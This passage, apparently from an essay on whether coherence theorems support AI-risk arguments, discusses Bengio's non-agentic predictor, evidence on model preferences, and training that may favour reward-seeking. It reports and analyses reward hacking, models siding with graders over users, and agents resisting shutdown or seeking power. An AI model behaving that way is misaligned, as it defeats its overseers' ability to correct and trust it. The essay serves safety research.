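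Bengio and colleagues avoid agents because of how developers train them. A developer may specify a goal loosely and get an agent that exploits the loophole. An agent may learn a goal that fits the training examples but differs from the intended one in other situations. It may also take control of whatever delivers its reward. Bengio and colleagues expect agents to try to stay switched on and gain power because both would help with nearly any goal, a reason that wouldn't apply to a system without goals.

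Bayesian methods matter here because a predictor can keep several theories in play. Suppose the guardrail has a credence of 0.9 in a theory on which some action has a 1% chance of causing harm, and 0.1 in a theory on which the chance is 50%. Averaging over both gives

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

If the limit is 5%, the guardrail blocks the action, whereas a system that used only the most probable theory would allow it. People have to set the limit, because the predictor's probabilities don't determine how much risk to accept.

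Sceptics can object that useful prediction requires agency. A scientist has to choose experiments, and anyone with an hour to answer a hard question has to choose what to think about. According to the 2025 proposal, designers can turn probabilistic predictions into experimental designs without a reinforcement-learning agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts any agency the system needs into separate code that people can inspect and that must pass the predictor's safety checks. This is a reasonable design, but adopting it largely means accepting the objection for the system as a whole. The paper's safety guarantees cover the predictor, not agents that someone might build around it.

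Another objection is that agency could arise without anyone designing it. In a well-known anecdote, an evolved tic-tac-toe program learned to make moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed while trying to represent the board. Nobody had programmed it to crash its opponents, but crashes counted as wins. A predictor might similarly learn to influence the world if its developers kept the versions whose predictions came true, because helping to cause an event makes a prediction of it more likely to be correct.

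The 2026 paper's main solution is to train the predictor on a fixed set of data, so that the effects of its answers never influence its training. This also means that developers can't choose between versions of the predictor based on how well they perform after release. A predictor trained this way can still learn that forecasting a bank's collapse might cause the collapse, but training never rewards it for causing one.

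Human writing is another possible source of goals, because a system trained to imitate people may imitate their wish to survive or deceive. Bengio and colleagues would therefore label most text as something that somebody said. The predictor would learn "the engineer wrote that the bridge is safe" rather than "the bridge is safe", and would treat the bridge's safety as a separate question. A stated goal would then be evidence about its author. They specify what this labelling must achieve but don't give a finished method.

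Self-fulfilling forecasts remain a problem. Suppose publishing a 90% chance that a bank will fail would cause a run and make the true chance 90%, while publishing a 5% chance would keep customers calm and make it 5%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so honesty alone doesn't determine which one to publish. The 2025 proposal is to ask for the probability in a world where the forecast has no influence. The later paper proposes that the surrounding code choose between the forecasts using explicit criteria.

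The paper also bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm with more than an acceptable probability even behind the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are sorted into bands by how far they are from the honest Bayesian answers, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is a limit on the factor by which training can increase any band's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

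How reassuring the bound is depends on how small R and C are. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would need many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards those errors for their effects. Both arguments are plausible, but they need to hold for a real network, where one internal feature might produce many errors at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might contain a hidden optimiser whose beliefs never appear in the network's explanations, but they argue that the optimiser would still have to make the kind of coordinated errors their bound covers.

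If the proposal works, its predictor will be an advanced system that has nearly Bayesian beliefs but is not an expected-utility maximiser, except in the trivial sense in which the twitching robot is one. Cox's theorem is relevant to how such a predictor should combine its probabilities, but not to whether it would have goals.

### Consistent preferences and noisy mistakes

Current language models provide some direct evidence about preferences. *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 study, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, then fitted utilities to their choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a circle like the pizza trader's, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer than smaller ones to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes.

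This evidence favours the view that more capable systems will fit expected utility theory better, but it has little to do with Cox's theorem. It also leaves mostly open whether the models' preferences are complete, because the models had to pick one outcome from each pair. An even split between two outcomes might mean that a model values them equally or that it has no ranking of them. Researchers could tell which by slightly improving one outcome and checking whether the model then favours it. A model's answers about outcomes also may not match what it does when carrying out a task.

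Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper, from early 2026, seems to suggest the opposite but measures something else. It divides a model's errors into bias, the part that recurs whenever the model attempts the same problem, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. It defines incoherence as variance's share of the total error. The longer models reasoned, the more incoherent their errors became. The effect of model size depended on the task, and in some settings larger models were more incoherent.

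A LessWrong critic objected in February 2026 that the paper overstated its case. Its definition of incoherence, the share of error due to variance, gives some grounds for caution. If a better model cuts bias from 40 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, variance's share rises from 50% to 67%, so the model counts as more incoherent although both kinds of error have fallen. The measure is also unrelated to coherence as the theorems define it. A pizza trader who repeats the same circle of trades every day has no variance, while an agent with orderly preferences might make many random slips. The paper is useful evidence about whether AI failures will look more like accidents or like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but it tests neither Cox's theorem nor expected utility.

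### Which goals does training favour?

Consistent preferences can be preferences for almost anything, so predicting an AI's behavior also requires predicting what it will want. One reinforcement-learning agent was rewarded during training for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right rather than seek the coin. Both goals earned the same score during training, and an agent with either goal could satisfy every axiom of expected utility.

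*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to study which traits spread during training. Suppose half of a model's answers are formal, and the formal ones happen to be better, scoring 1.2 points on average against 0.8 for the others. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its score, the formal share rises from 50% to 60%, even though formality itself was not rewarded. The paper describes an experiment with a small artificial system in which a trait was correlated with quality but was not part of the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. It could not spread or decline if none of the available actions showed it.

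Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduced a way to measure such pressures. Its framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. One possible reason is the number of chances each strategy gets to succeed. Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts in one environment. A trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards each have 10,000 chances. If developers spread the attempts evenly over 100 environments, each local trick has 100 chances, but the general habit still has 10,000.

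*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be before such reasoning takes over. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of these two quantities. This is a hypothesis about real training, but its prediction is specific enough to test experimentally.

Experiments so far have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach each version that its grader and some other authority, such as its users, wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. The method also picked out a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. According to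 Apollo Research, the average shift in the grader's favour was 86% for that model and 33% for the original. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate the main effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. So this kind of training doesn't always seem to produce reward-seeking, though the two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results conflict.

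None of this work tests Cox's theorem or expected utility theory, because it is about which goals AI systems develop, and neither theory specifies an agent's goals. A reward-seeker might have consistent or inconsistent preferences, and good or bad credences.

### Arguments for AI risk that don't use the theorems

The same research shows that one can argue advanced AI is dangerous without citing a coherence theorem. Training may favour motives that nobody intended, and companies have commercial reasons to build capable agents before they know how to control those motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers several motives that training might favour, including the pursuit of reward in the current episode, and says that their emergence is far from certain. Bengio's 2025 proposal also argues from training methods. Critics of these arguments have to dispute claims about machine learning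 and business, because a gap in the proof of Cox's theorem would not refute them.

The danger of the feared behaviour doesn't depend on expected utility, either. In a world without chance, where every action has one known result, an agent would never need to average utilities. But if it wanted something that people would stop it from getting, it would still have a reason to prevent them from switching it off.

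Incomplete preferences don't remove such reasons by themselves. The agent that can't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album still prefers either one with a dollar to the same item without it, so it has a reason to acquire money whichever it ends up with. Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to make an AI accept shutdown, but this requires a particular gap, in which the AI has no preference between being shut down earlier and later. Experiments are needed to find out whether developers can train an AI to have that gap and keep it.
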